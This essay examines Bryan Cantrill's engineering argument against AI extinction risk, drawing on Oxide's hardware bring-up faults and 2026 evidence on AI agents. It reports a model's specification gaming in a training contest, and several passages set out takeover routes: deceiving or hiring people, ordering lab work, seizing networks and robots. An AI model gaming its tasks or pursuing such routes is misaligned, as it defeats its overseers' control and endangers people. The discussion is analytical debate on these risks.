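# Bryan Cantrill's engineering argument against AI extinction risk

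## Who Bryan Cantrill is and the argument he set out to answer

Bryan Cantrill is an American software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Oxide Computer Company. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will not drive humanity extinct, because an AI would have to make new things in the physical world to kill everyone, and making things takes more than intelligence.

Cantrill first argued this at length in June 2023 in *Okay, Doomer*, an episode of *Oxide and Friends*, the podcast he hosts with the engineer Adam Leventhal. He developed the argument that October in *Intelligence is not Enough*, a talk at the Monktoberfest technology conference, and returned to it in September 2026 in an essay, *The contagion of fear*. "Doomerism" is his dismissive word for the belief that AI poses a serious extinction risk.

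Extinction risk here means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Cantrill holds his opponents to that literal meaning, arguing that a program that killed millions would be a horror but that humanity would survive it. In the slides for his 2023 talk, *Intelligence is not enough*, he called the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) "de minimis", or too small to bother about. But he does not think AI is harmless, and in the same line he warned against treating extinction and no risk at all as the only two choices.

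### What Cantrill is a witness to

Cantrill studied computer science at Brown University and in 1996 joined Sun Microsystems, a maker of servers and workstations. He, Leventhal and Mike Shapiro wrote DTrace there, and it came out in 2005. DTrace lets engineers watch a running operating system and its programs in real time, so they can investigate a problem on a machine that is serving customers without stopping it. It now works on macOS, Linux and Windows, among others. Cantrill left in 2010, after Oracle had bought Sun, and spent nine years at Joyent, a cloud-computing company, the last five as chief technology officer.

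Cantrill helped found Oxide in 2019. The company designs rack-scale computers, in which a whole cabinet of servers is sold as one machine and works as one. It designed the computer, the network switch and the backplane that replaces the cabling, and wrote nearly all the software, including the firmware that first starts the hardware. When Cantrill pitched the idea, two of the people he approached independently burst out laughing (fondly, he says). The main evidence for his argument is the faults his team then met during bring-up, the stage when engineers first power on new hardware and debug it.

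Cantrill's experience qualifies him to speak about what it takes to get a new and complicated machine to run. He has no such expertise in biology, and he told the Monktoberfest audience that he could not speak to novel bioweapons. He also said he knew molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom, only as an amateur who had read a book on it in the 1990s before realising that nobody had built any such machines. In the 2026 essay he calls building computers his "own (narrow) domain of expertise". His statements about what AI systems lack, such as willpower and desire, also fall outside that domain. He has no record in machine learning comparable to his record in computer systems.

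Two weeks after that essay, Cantrill (2026) generalized the point in *Fool's Expertise*, arguing that experience with one kind of system gives people unwarranted authority on another. His example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Cantrill thinks Hinton got this wrong because he had not asked what radiologists do besides read images. A single expert is even less reliable on catastrophes, which involve long chains of causes across different fields, because someone who understands one cause may not understand the next.

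The rule also applies to Cantrill. He can speak from experience about how hard Oxide's computer was to build. In the talk, he adds that a bioweapon would be harder, but that step of the argument is for biologists to judge, and his wider conclusion relies on the comparison.

### The case for extinction risk

The fullest recent statement of the view Cantrill opposes is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who defends the same position, goes through it with his guests claim by claim. He asked the programmer Casey Muratori whether AI can become enormously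 powerful, whether it would preserve humanity, and whether it would seek power.

The argument about power starts from the premise that there is no known reason for AI ability to stop at the human level. Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots and coding assistants, have improved quickly, and an AI good enough at AI research could help design its own successor. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted in Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, stated the underlying premise as "intelligence is power". He said in an interview excerpted in BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) that humans dominate the planet "pretty much entirely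 because we're smarter than the other creatures now". Cantrill flatly rejects that premise in the title of his talk.

Greater ability would be welcome if the AI wanted what people want, but those who hold this view see no reason to count on that. They appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so becoming more intelligent does not make a system kinder. Developers do not program an LLM's goals directly. They train it until it behaves well on the cases they try, and a system can pass those cases while pursuing something else. It would not need to hate humans to be a danger to them. Under a second thesis, instrumental convergence, nearly every goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and humans have the resources and can switch it off. Shapira's *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* discusses why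 a superintelligence that does not already value humanity would not spare it.

Yudkowsky and Cantrill disagree about whether the case for AI extinction risk has to explain how an AI would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to chess. A beginner playing a strong program can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves will defeat them, since a beginner who could foresee those moves would be as strong as the program. Yudkowsky concludes that not knowing what weapon an AI would use is no comfort. Cantrill's main objection is that nobody has explained how the AI would do it. On the podcast with Leventhal, he demanded "the actual mechanism by which humanity is destroyed" and ruled out nuclear war as an answer, because an AI that launched missiles would be using somebody else's doomsday device.

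The chess comparison supports the modest point that people can have good reason to expect defeat without knowing what form it will take. But a chess program's moves always take effect exactly as chosen and consume no resources, and the program has the complete rules of the game. Cantrill disputes that a superintelligence would find the physical world anything like that, and the comparison cannot settle the question.

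Defenders of the case for extinction risk answer the objection that software has no hands by saying that an AI could pay, persuade or deceive people, order parts and laboratory work over the internet, and break into computers and use whatever they control. Yudkowsky's example in 2023 was a laboratory that makes proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email. Some people argued to Cantrill that an AGI with a credit card could order its own circuit boards online. People who build AI systems now worry at least about the threat to computer networks. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. An AI that controlled the internet would still need to do more to kill everyone, and Cantrill's argument applies to those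 remaining steps.

People in this debate often express their fear as p(doom), the probability they give to AI leading to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shear's ran from 5% to 50%, as Zahn (2023) reported in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*. Shapira's is 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI's aims in line with human intentions, gave a figure above 10% in September 2026. These figures refer to different outcomes. Hubinger meant human extinction within ten years, Shear meant a massive AI disaster, and the 22% that BGR attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano is for an AI takeover, which some humans might survive. In his slides, Cantrill dismisses a 5% estimate of extinction as having "zero methodology".

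### What the campaigners of 2023 asked for

The fear became a public demand in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for an AI pause. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. About 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By the end of the month, people from AI start-ups were debating the six-month term in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*.

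Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* that same month, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, as quoted in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. The *TIME* article is notorious for a passage on air strikes that people often misreport. Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on a ban and enforce it even against countries that had not joined, if necessary by destroying a rogue data center from the air. He did not call on private individuals to attack anyone.

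Shapira complains that critics mischaracterize the passage, and Cantrill's version on stage, "we should bomb their data centers", leaves out both the agreement and the governments. The proposal is not mild even with them included, because Yudkowsky accepted that enforcement might lead to armed conflict between nations and thought preventing the training of a superintelligence was worth some risk of nuclear war. Cantrill, who regards any enforced pause as authoritarian, had good reason to be alarmed even if his paraphrase was loose.

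A more cautious statement followed in May. According to Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, hundreds of scientists and industry leaders declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no policy, but it made it hard to describe the fear as limited to a few people on the internet, which is roughly how Cantrill described it that autumn.

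### What provoked the rebuttal

Cantrill came to the subject through Twitter, where he followed Shapira for his attacks on "web3", a wave of blockchain ventures that both men thought hollow. He was dismayed to find that Shapira was afraid of AI. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, a major promoter of web3, published an essay mocking that fear. Cantrill agreed with Andreessen that extinction was a fantasy but disagreed with nearly every conclusion Andreessen drew from that, because the essay also dismissed work on AI ethics and safety. He asked on the podcast whether there could be "a moderate middle".

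Cantrill found something specific to rebut in a passage from Shear that Shapira had quoted. He and Leventhal complained that people who feared extinction had until then been vague, which made the fear easy to spread and hard to answer. In Cantrill's retelling, the AI would master programming, then chip design, then power distribution, and everything else it needed to build a better computer for itself. Leventhal added materials science to the list. Both men had spent years working on a new computer, so this was a subject they knew. The list comes from their paraphrase, and Shear's own words may have been more careful. In the remarks that BGR reports, he speaks of an AI able to design another AI and does not list the fields it would have to master.

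The source was probably Shear's long interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, which The Logan Bartlett Show's *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023) released on 16 June, ten days before the podcast. Nearly twenty minutes of the interview are about AI. Cantrill also read out the phrase "universe destroying bomb", which SCMP's *OpenAI's new 'super opinionated' CEO Emmett Shear* credits to Shear as a description of AI. OpenAI's board made Shear interim chief executive that November.

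A tweet prompted the October talk. Cantrill read it to the audience without naming its writer, and said he had picked it as representative of many. The writer professed to like the style of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation, but had reluctantly come to support a pause. The writer argued that intelligence is the most powerful force in the world and that AGI is very close. There might be a better than 95% chance of it going extremely well, the writer said, but a 5% chance of annihilation was much too high, and the writer asked what the rush was. The writer compared the spread of AI to giving everyone on Earth a nuclear weapon based on "vibes", and added that "no substantial counter-argument has been offered to the existential risk concerns".

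Cantrill took that last sentence as a challenge. "All right, here I am," he told the room. He set aside nuclear weapons, because serious people had worried about them since the start of the atomic age, and he also set aside the AI's motives and the countermeasures humans might take. That left the novel bioweapon and the nanotechnology. Making either one would require engineering, and he asked whether intelligence alone is enough to do engineering.

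## Why Cantrill says intelligence is not enough to build things

The argument Cantrill gave at Monktoberfest is short, and he spent most of the talk defending one step of it. Its premises run as follows:

1. An AI that set out to kill every human would have to make a new weapon.
2. Making a new weapon is engineering, which means working within the limits of physics and mathematics to produce something that did not exist before.
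3. Engineering takes more than intelligence. Engineers have to experiment in the physical world, and they need resilience, teamwork, rigor, curiosity and optimism to carry on when the experiments fail.
4. A computer program has no body to experiment with, and it lacks the willpower, desire and drive that those qualities depend on.
5. An AI therefore cannot engineer on its own, and the scenarios in which it wipes out humanity fail.

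The first premise depends on excluding existing nuclear weapons. On the podcast, Cantrill called an AI's use of them "cheating". Excluding them keeps the discussion within his expertise, but the argument then covers only weapons that an AI would have to invent. It does not show that an AI could not use existing ones.

Cantrill's conclusion also applies only to engineering without people. He grants that AI can be useful to engineers, so he has not ruled out a person using an AI to make a weapon. He deals more quickly with the idea of an AI talking people into doing its physical work. "I don't really buy it", he said, adding that he could not see how an AI would succeed even if everyone wanted to help it.

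Cantrill borrows his daughter's phrase for the fourth premise, that AI "has no arms or legs". He told the audience that this lack becomes "really load-bearing when you want to kill off all the humans".

Cantrill leaves human resistance out of his argument, although he and Leventhal discussed it. They imagined teenagers sabotaging an AI's supply chain, and they gave one serious example. A secure computer accepts only firmware with a valid digital signature, so someone has to guard the secret keys that produce the signatures. Oxide keeps its most important keys in a safe deposit box at a bank. An AI with its own computers would have to protect its keys from people trying hard to get them.

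### Five faults in one computer

The evidence for the third premise comes from Oxide's bring-up. Cantrill picked five of the many faults and says that Oxide would have had no product if any one of them had gone unsolved.

The first involved the processor, an AMD chip. A processor stays in reset, an idle state, until its power supply is ready, and then it fetches its first instructions. Oxide's never fetched them. It went through its power-on sequence, did nothing for 1.25 seconds and started over.

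The engineers suspected the power, but it tested well on an AMD device that plugs into the processor's socket. They described what they tried next in Oxide and Friends' *Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2021). AMD's documentation said they could leave one pin unconnected, which dated from when a keyboard could reset a computer. AMD suggested checking it anyway, so Eric Aasen soldered a wire slightly thicker than a human hair to a contact under the socket. The processor kept resetting. Rick Altherr removed about 40 components from a working AMD reference board to try to make it fail the same way, but it kept booting. Aasen then found a real defect, a 0.9-volt supply that dropped by a tenth of a volt, and fixed it by taping a new layer of copper to the board. AMD's engineers said they had never seen power so good, but the processor still kept resetting.

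The clue came when someone at AMD mentioned in passing a support ticket about a reset loop caused by a missing message, and Aasen looked the message up. As the processor starts, it sends requests for different voltages to the voltage regulator, the chip that controls its power. The regulator should change the voltage and then send back a packet to confirm the change. Aasen captured the traffic and found that the regulator was changing the voltage correctly but never sending the confirmation, so the processor started over. AMD's test device had missed this because it measured the voltage but did not check for the packet. Oxide had spent several weeks finding the fault, which was a bug in the regulator's firmware. Cantrill said in *Andreessen’s Folly*, a talk he gave at the trading firm Jane Street in late 2025, that the regulator's maker, Renesas, had already fixed the bug in a newer version.

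Next, the chip that connects the server to the network would not come out of reset either. In Oxide and Friends' *More Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2022), the engineers say they first blamed its clock, the steady pulse that paces a chip's work. They found two clock sources on the board instead of one. They removed both and supplied a clean external signal, but the chip failed exactly as before.

Altherr then took a working plug-in card that used the same chip and changed its parts to match Oxide's design until it broke, which took about three tries. The problem was a resistor that holds one pin at a low voltage so that the chip selects the right clock at start-up. Oxide's schematic specified 10,000 ohms, and the working card had about 500. A smaller resistor pulls the pin down harder, and this one had to overcome a resistor inside the chip that was pulling the pin up. Altherr's colleagues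 had already tried 1,000 ohms without success, though that should have been enough according to the specification. A 499-ohm resistor worked. Altherr said on Oxide and Friends that he probably would not have tried the experiment if he had known about the 1,000-ohm attempts.

The same chip then started only some of the time. It exchanges data with the processor over several parallel lanes, which both ends have to tune whenever the machine starts, and sometimes some of the lanes failed. Cantrill's team could see from the processor's status records where the tuning had stopped, but not why. Eventually they found that resetting the chip a second time fixed the problem. The fault had gone unnoticed for 19 years because the start-up firmware in other computers, which Oxide had replaced with its own, always sends two resets. Cantrill assumes it does so to accommodate some other faulty device that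 everyone has forgotten.

The fourth fault took the least time to find. Oxide received a new version of a small board that connects the storage drives to the server, and none of the drives worked. The engineer who drew the layout feared his changes were to blame. Cantrill says the team found the cause in about 80 minutes by looking at the board. Someone at the factory had loaded the wrong reel into the machine that places components, so the board had an inverter, which reverses a single input, instead of an AND gate, which gives an "on" signal only when all its inputs are on. The manufacturer reworked about 1,200 boards in roughly 96 hours. On the podcast, Cantrill asked someone to walk him through how an AI would have debugged that. When a listener suggested that an AI would not make such a mistake, he replied that a human had made it on a loading dock.

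The last fault was in software, and the team describes it in Oxide and Friends' *Adventures in Data Corruption*. Some servers refused to start after an installation because they had received a corrupt copy of the operating system. John Gallagher, who worked on the installer, could not explain the corruption, so before going on vacation he added two checks, one when the data arrived and one after the server had written them to disk. He expected the second check to fail, but the first one did. Rain Paharia then changed the program to stop and print the data whenever it received a long run of zeros, which the real file did not contain. The program stopped, but the data it printed were correct.

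Leventhal noticed that the failures clustered in one range of memory addresses. He was embarrassed to bring it up, and told Oxide and Friends he had felt he was "doing astrology on virtual addresses". But a colleague recognized the range. An operating system keeps tables that translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. Oxide's had made a temporary entry in that range during start-up and failed to delete it. Modern processors save time by loading data before it is known to be needed, and AMD's chip loaded the leftover entry this way and kept it for quick reference. When the operating system later copied incoming data to a program that used the same address, it sometimes followed the leftover entry and put the data in the wrong place. Deleting the entry solved the problem. AMD did not accept that its chip was at fault, but was willing to add a note to its documentation.

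### What Cantrill concludes from the faults

Cantrill says each fault revealed an emergent property, a behavior that appears only when the parts work together. These properties often appeared where one part met another. He told the Monktoberfest audience that the documentation was misleading and that the breakthrough was "something that a hyper-intelligent super-being would not suggest", because on paper it would not work. Engineers try such things because they are curious, stubborn, or out of better ideas.

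Cantrill's best example comes from his years at Sun. One disk in a set of 48 identical ones was extremely slow, and a colleague suggested going to look at it before lunch. Cantrill thought this was a terrible idea because he didn't expect the cause to be visible. They went anyway, pulled out the drive and found that its screws had come loose and it was shaking badly.

Cantrill considers teamwork just as important. Nielsen's *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"* records him asking whether anyone who talks about superintelligence also talks about "super collaboration or super teamwork". Oxide hires people for a written list of values as well as for ability, and Cantrill thinks choosing an engineering team by exam results would be comical.

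The faults support some parts of Cantrill's account better than others. The second reset and the 499-ohm resistor fit his description, since both worked even though the specification gave no reason to try them. The processor fault does not fit, because the experiments that should have made no difference, such as wiring up the keyboard pin, made none, and the fix was to send a message that the specification required. The wrong part and the leftover memory entry were ordinary mistakes, and anyone would have expected correcting them to work. Even the resistor was less mysterious than it sounds in the talk. The network chip's maker used about 500 ohms in its own reference design, and Oxide's engineers said on Oxide and Friends that measuring the voltage at the pin would have shown them the problem.

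The five cases better support a plainer claim, that able engineers with a careful design and help from their suppliers still did not have a working machine until they had built it, watched it fail and found out why. Somebody also had to solder, probe or inspect in three of the cases. The team fixed the other two problems by changing software, and did much of the search for the memory problem over video calls.

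### One deleted line

On the podcast, Cantrill and Leventhal also said that a machine is fragile while people are still making it. A finished laptop is sturdy, but a single small defect during its development could have kept it from working at all. Their example was a mistake Leventhal made the day before they were due to add DTrace, their tool for watching a running system, to Sun's operating system. He had volunteered to remove an older tracing tool, a change of about 10,000 lines, and he deleted one line too many. That line started the first disk operation on a few old machines, which would not boot without it. They failed too early for the usual debugging methods to work. Cantrill suspected his own riskier changes, and the team found the missing line only by reading through the code.

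Cantrill argues that nobody can approximate their way to a working computer, because billions of instructions have to be exactly right before it will even start. Leventhal wondered whether people had got the wrong idea from LLMs, whose output can be useful when it is only roughly right. Cantrill applied the same reasoning to the suggestion that an AGI could order its own circuit boards. He said that might work for a simple board with two or four layers, but not for a big one, and the board would arrive with faults like Oxide's. He thought it would be entertaining for perhaps 30 minutes to let ChatGPT direct a bring-up while people did the soldering, but then it would become clear that they were not getting closer to a working machine.

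### Forecasts that hold everything else still

Cantrill's second objection does not depend on engineering. He thinks people who fear AI imagine the technology changing while everyone else carries on as before. Economists call this kind of assumption *ceteris paribus*, and Cantrill, who had planned as a teenager to become an economist, met it in a university course. Another student kept protesting that nobody can hold an economy still. Cantrill was annoyed at first, then decided the student was right and went into computer science. He admits to having done something similar himself. He saw the American housing bubble coming about five years too early, and says that in picturing the crash he forgot how readily people adapt.

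Cantrill suggested the year 2000 computer bug as a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. Many people expected computers to fail worldwide when the date changed, but very little happened. In 2025, he returned to the subject and said this was because "we spent a lot of time preparing for it". That supports his view that people adapt, but they adapted because somebody had warned them, which makes it an awkward example for an argument against raising the alarm.

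Cantrill's other precedent is nanotechnology. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, warning that new technologies, including nanotechnology, could endanger humanity. The feared outcome was "gray goo", in which molecule-sized machines that copy themselves would consume everything, including people. Cantrill, who was working at Sun, had to calm his mother's book club. In Cantrill's retelling, Joy wrote that scientist friends had told him such machines were physically impossible, and that he regretted having listened to them for so long. Cantrill wonders how Joy feels about that regret now, since nobody has built the machines.

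He also thinks there are good reasons why nobody has built a molecular assembler. One is that the molecular machinery in living cells works in water, whereas Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of assemblers, wanted machines that would work without it. At Monktoberfest, Cantrill joked that this meant inventing a new branch of chemistry. He referred anyone still worried to the debate between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that the assemblers could not work.

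The precedent counts directly against any scenario in which an AI uses nanotechnology as a weapon, since the AI would have to build something like gray goo, which decades of interest in nanotechnology have not produced. It counts less against fear of AI in general, because the machines Joy worried about existed only on paper, while AI systems are already in use and improving quickly.

### The restatement of 2026

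In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill restates the engineering argument in two paragraphs. He still says that engineering needs human character, but he now gives equal weight to action in the physical world and to reasoning about it. He writes that the people he is answering like to skip this part by saying that robots will do the work. He replies that robots cannot do it today and do not seem likely to learn in time to fit the forecasts.

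Hubinger's forecast, one of the forecasts Cantrill was answering, covers the next ten years, and Cantrill's new claim about robots is limited to the same period. That makes it more modest than his 2023 claim that programs lack something engineering requires, which had no time limit. The new claim would be wrong if robots learned to do an engineer's bench work within the decade.

The second paragraph adds a premise that was not in the talk. Cantrill argues that digital systems have only as much power in the physical world as people permit, because people designed the physical systems that AI acts through and built in human accountability and control. This covers more than the argument about making weapons, since it also applies to an AI that tried to take over existing laboratories, factories or vehicles. But it depends on people being able to withhold or withdraw permission, and an AI that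 broke into a control system would be using access that nobody had given it.

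## Can AI do engineering without human hands and character?

Engineers liked the Monktoberfest talk, but mostly for reasons other than its conclusion about extinction. Nielsen called it a "cogent case for the values of our humanity" and never mentioned extinction in his notes. He took the Oxide faults as a reason to stop prizing intelligence above everything else. Another software engineer, who had argued in a 2018 conference talk that AI would only make the dullest parts of programming more efficient, called Cantrill's version "the talk I wish I had given". Both were thinking about whether a machine could replace the people in their own trade. Someone can agree with Cantrill about that and still wonder whether an AI could build a weapon.

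There are few direct rebuttals. The main one comes from Shapira, the podcaster whose fear of AI had originally dismayed Cantrill. He devoted a 65-minute episode to the talk. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) summarized Cantrill as saying that no AI could outdo human engineering teams at building physical things because the work is too complex. Shapira answered, "I completely disagree."

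That summary changes the claim a little. Cantrill said that an AI cannot engineer on its own at all, so even a mediocre AI engineer that never matched Oxide's team would prove him wrong. Shapira's own case depends on a far better one. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) told debaters at a conference in Berkeley that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to give the first ones the right aims, and that the outcome would be lethal even if people got the aims right. Cantrill's argument applies to the first step, because "godlike" assumes an AI can engineer on its own.

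### What the word "intelligence" covers

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "intelligence". Cantrill treats it as roughly what an exam measures, and he is plainly right that engineers need more than that. People who fear superintelligence use the word for whatever lets a system get results, which includes planning, choosing experiments, noticing an odd reading and carrying on after a failure. A system that passed every exam but gave up when its first circuit board failed would not be a superintelligence by their definition.

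Cantrill can accept the wider meaning and still object that no program has these further qualities, since they depend on willpower and desire. But resilience at Oxide meant that when one experiment failed, somebody thought of another and ran it. A program that keeps running sensible experiments has done the same job, whether or not it wants anything. If wanting does matter, its absence ought to show in the program's behavior, for example when it gives up early, ignores a strange clue or settles for a false fix. By 2026, some researchers had looked for those failures.

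The difficulty of the work also doesn't show that an AI couldn't do it. Cantrill said on the o11ycast episode *Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill* that Oxide brought its first product to market in about three and a half years, which people who knew what the company was attempting considered very fast. Oxide's faults were hard, but ordinary (if very good) engineers solved them. To conclude that an AI could not have solved them, Cantrill needs his separate premise about what programs lack, which the faults illustrate but do not prove.

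### Borrowed hands

The obvious reply to "no arms or legs" is that an AI could get people to do the physical work by hiring them, persuading them or lying to them about its purpose. Cantrill said he did not believe this, and predicted that people soldering on ChatGPT's instructions would soon see they were getting nowhere. But that prediction is about bad instructions rather than a lack of hands, since people would be doing the soldering.

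Oxide also separated the thinking from the manual work. Its engineers did much of the search for the memory fault over video calls, and a manufacturer reworked the 1,200 faulty boards. An AI that knew what to try next could likewise pay people to solder. So an AI's lack of hands supports Cantrill's argument less than he suggests, and the argument depends mostly on whether an AI could direct the work.

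A hostile AI that hired people would also have to keep them from realizing what they were building through weeks of failed experiments, while asking suppliers the kind of detailed questions Oxide asked AMD. People who debug a device for weeks tend to learn what it does. This seems a better objection to the hired-hands scenario than the one Cantrill gave.

People may also willingly build the hands an AI lacks, because companies have commercial reasons to make robots for factory and laboratory work. An AI that controlled enough of these robots would not have to recruit anybody. Cantrill replied in 2026 that robots will probably not be ready in time to fit the extinction forecasts, but that is no reason to think they never will be.

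Simulation is another way around the problem. An AI could test its designs in many simulations that differ from each other about as much as they differ from real life, and keep only the designs that work in every simulation. It would still have to adapt the design to the real world, but that might be much less work than inventing it. Oxide's experience suggests that the remaining work would include finding faults that simulations miss. A simulated voltage regulator would probably have sent the confirmation packet, because the specification required one, and hardly anyone would think to simulate a factory worker loading the wrong reel. An AI would have learned of both faults the way Oxide did, when a real machine failed.

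### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software engineering needs no hands, so it is a cleaner test of Cantrill's claim that programs "cannot engineer autonomously". The best-known case of 2026 is Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who began Bun in 2021, describes using Anthropic's Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

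The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four working copies of the code and ran 16 Claudes in each. They rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every change had to pass two reviews in which the reviewer tried to find fault. None of the resulting code compiled, so Claude then worked through some 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours.

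*The Rustification of Bun* reports that the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. It also quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year. In July the programmer Simon Willison searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Willison (2026) concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

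Claude's work on Bun counts against Cantrill's argument that nobody can approximate their way to a working computer. Claude's first version was so approximate that it would not compile, and Claude got it working by repeatedly fixing the errors the compiler reported. There is no sign that this took willpower, as opposed to persistence in the ordinary sense of the word.

The work was not fully autonomous, however. Sumner chose the project, designed the process, and reorganized the agents when they ran too slowly. He also gave them a working program to copy, so they did not have to decide what Bun should do.

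Programming also suits AI because code is easy to check, as Dave Beckett, an engineer who keeps large systems running, explains in *A World Model for Operations* (2026). A machine can compile code, run the tests and easily get a pass or fail, and developers can train a model on millions of these results. Beckett argues that his own work has no equivalent, because whether a live system is behaving correctly depends on many things at once and changes over time. Engineers often find out that a system isn't working correctly only when something breaks.

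Bring-up seems to fall between the two. A server that will not start has clearly failed, which is the kind of plain signal programmers get. But Oxide's engineers often had to solder a wire or change a part to get one more result, and they could seldom tell from the result where to look next. An AI that learns by making a huge number of quick, easy attempts would lose much of its advantage there.

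### Unpublished research questions

Agents have done much worse when nobody could give them a clear target. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of this by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents got six days, a virtual machine, access to graphics processors and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results.

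The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues blamed several habits. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, tracked their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. They were also bad at abandoning failing approaches, and unimaginative when the research design turned out to be flawed. A second model, run with different supporting software, failed in the same ways.

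The sample is only two papers, and the judges had worked on the same questions themselves. Still, this is the best support that Cantrill's account of character has received from outside Oxide. An engineer who could not abandon a bad idea, or respond inventively to a faulty plan, would have been no use to him during bring-up. But Kirgis and colleagues found faults in the behavior of particular models, which developers may be able to train out, whereas Cantrill claimed that the qualities he needed are human ones that a program cannot have.

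A smaller experiment from the same month suggests that at least one of these habits is changing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted a known method, and every run of both shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable introduced new ideas. It also excelled at specification gaming, which means scoring well in ways the task's designers did not intend. Specification gaming would be a serious problem in bring-up, because a false fix leaves the machine broken.

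### Drawings, measurements and machines

The evidence on physical engineering is thinner and mostly concerns work that an AI can deliver as a file. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on whole freelance projects of the kind people sell online. The projects include architecture and computer-aided design (CAD) as well as animation, data analysis and web applications. The best system completed 2.5% of them when the test began in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, about twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

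That is fast improvement from a low base, but the best system still failed at five out of six projects. The figure combines all the kinds of work, so we can't tell from it how the CAD projects went. Even a finished CAD design still has to be built, and Oxide's troubles began when it turned its own careful design into boards.

In *Your AI Can't Engineer (Yet)*, Theodoros Galanos (2026) warned an audience in Melbourne that AI systems produce engineering designs that look complete and professional but fail when engineers try to use them. Some contain compliance requirements that the AI has made up. Others are technically correct but ignore the circumstances of the job or are otherwise unacceptable to the profession. His complaint is about present systems, as the "yet" in his title indicates.

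One newer test resembles Cantrill's example of Oxide's documentation misleading its engineers. As Clark describes it, an agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts and stores heat. It gets a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and it can design four more experiments. It must report its answers with margins of error and predict a measurement it is not allowed to make. The agent does not know whether it can trust the simulator, which may be too coarse or leave out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample or heat escaping through its sides. In other cases the simulator is fine but the data are uninformative.

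When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only when set to reason for as long as they could. Cantrill had said that a hyper-intelligent being would not suggest what worked at Oxide, because on paper it should not have worked. Here, two AI systems were given a faulty simulator and used experiments to overcome its errors. But the test is much simpler than bring-up. The agent works with one sample and one kind of physics and does not have to build or repair anything, while Oxide's engineers had to consider the power supply, the firmware, the factory and AMD's chip.

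None of these systems took a new machine from a drawing to a working product. The heat test weakens the part of Cantrill's argument that relies on character, the claim that an AI cannot reason past a misleading description. His point about physical work holds up better, because the agents delivered files and answers, and somebody else would have to build the product.

### AI at Oxide

Cantrill and Leventhal ended the description of their 2023 episode with the challenge "let's see AIs help us before we worry about our own obsolescence!" Within three years AI was helping them. In December 2025 Oxide published *Using LLMs at Oxide*, which Willison credits to Cantrill and which the company has since revised. The guidance encourages employees to use LLMs but does not require them to.

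In its guidance, Oxide judges each use of an LLM by five of the company's values, in order of priority. Responsibility comes first, meaning that employees answer for whatever they produce, however much of it an LLM generated. Rigor is second, and an LLM can help it by exposing holes in someone's reasoning or harm it by replacing that reasoning. Empathy is third, and covers both whoever will read the result and whoever wrote what the LLM is reading. Teamwork is fourth, and depends on colleagues being able to trust each other's work. Urgency is last, and Oxide criticizes companies that put speed ahead of everything else.

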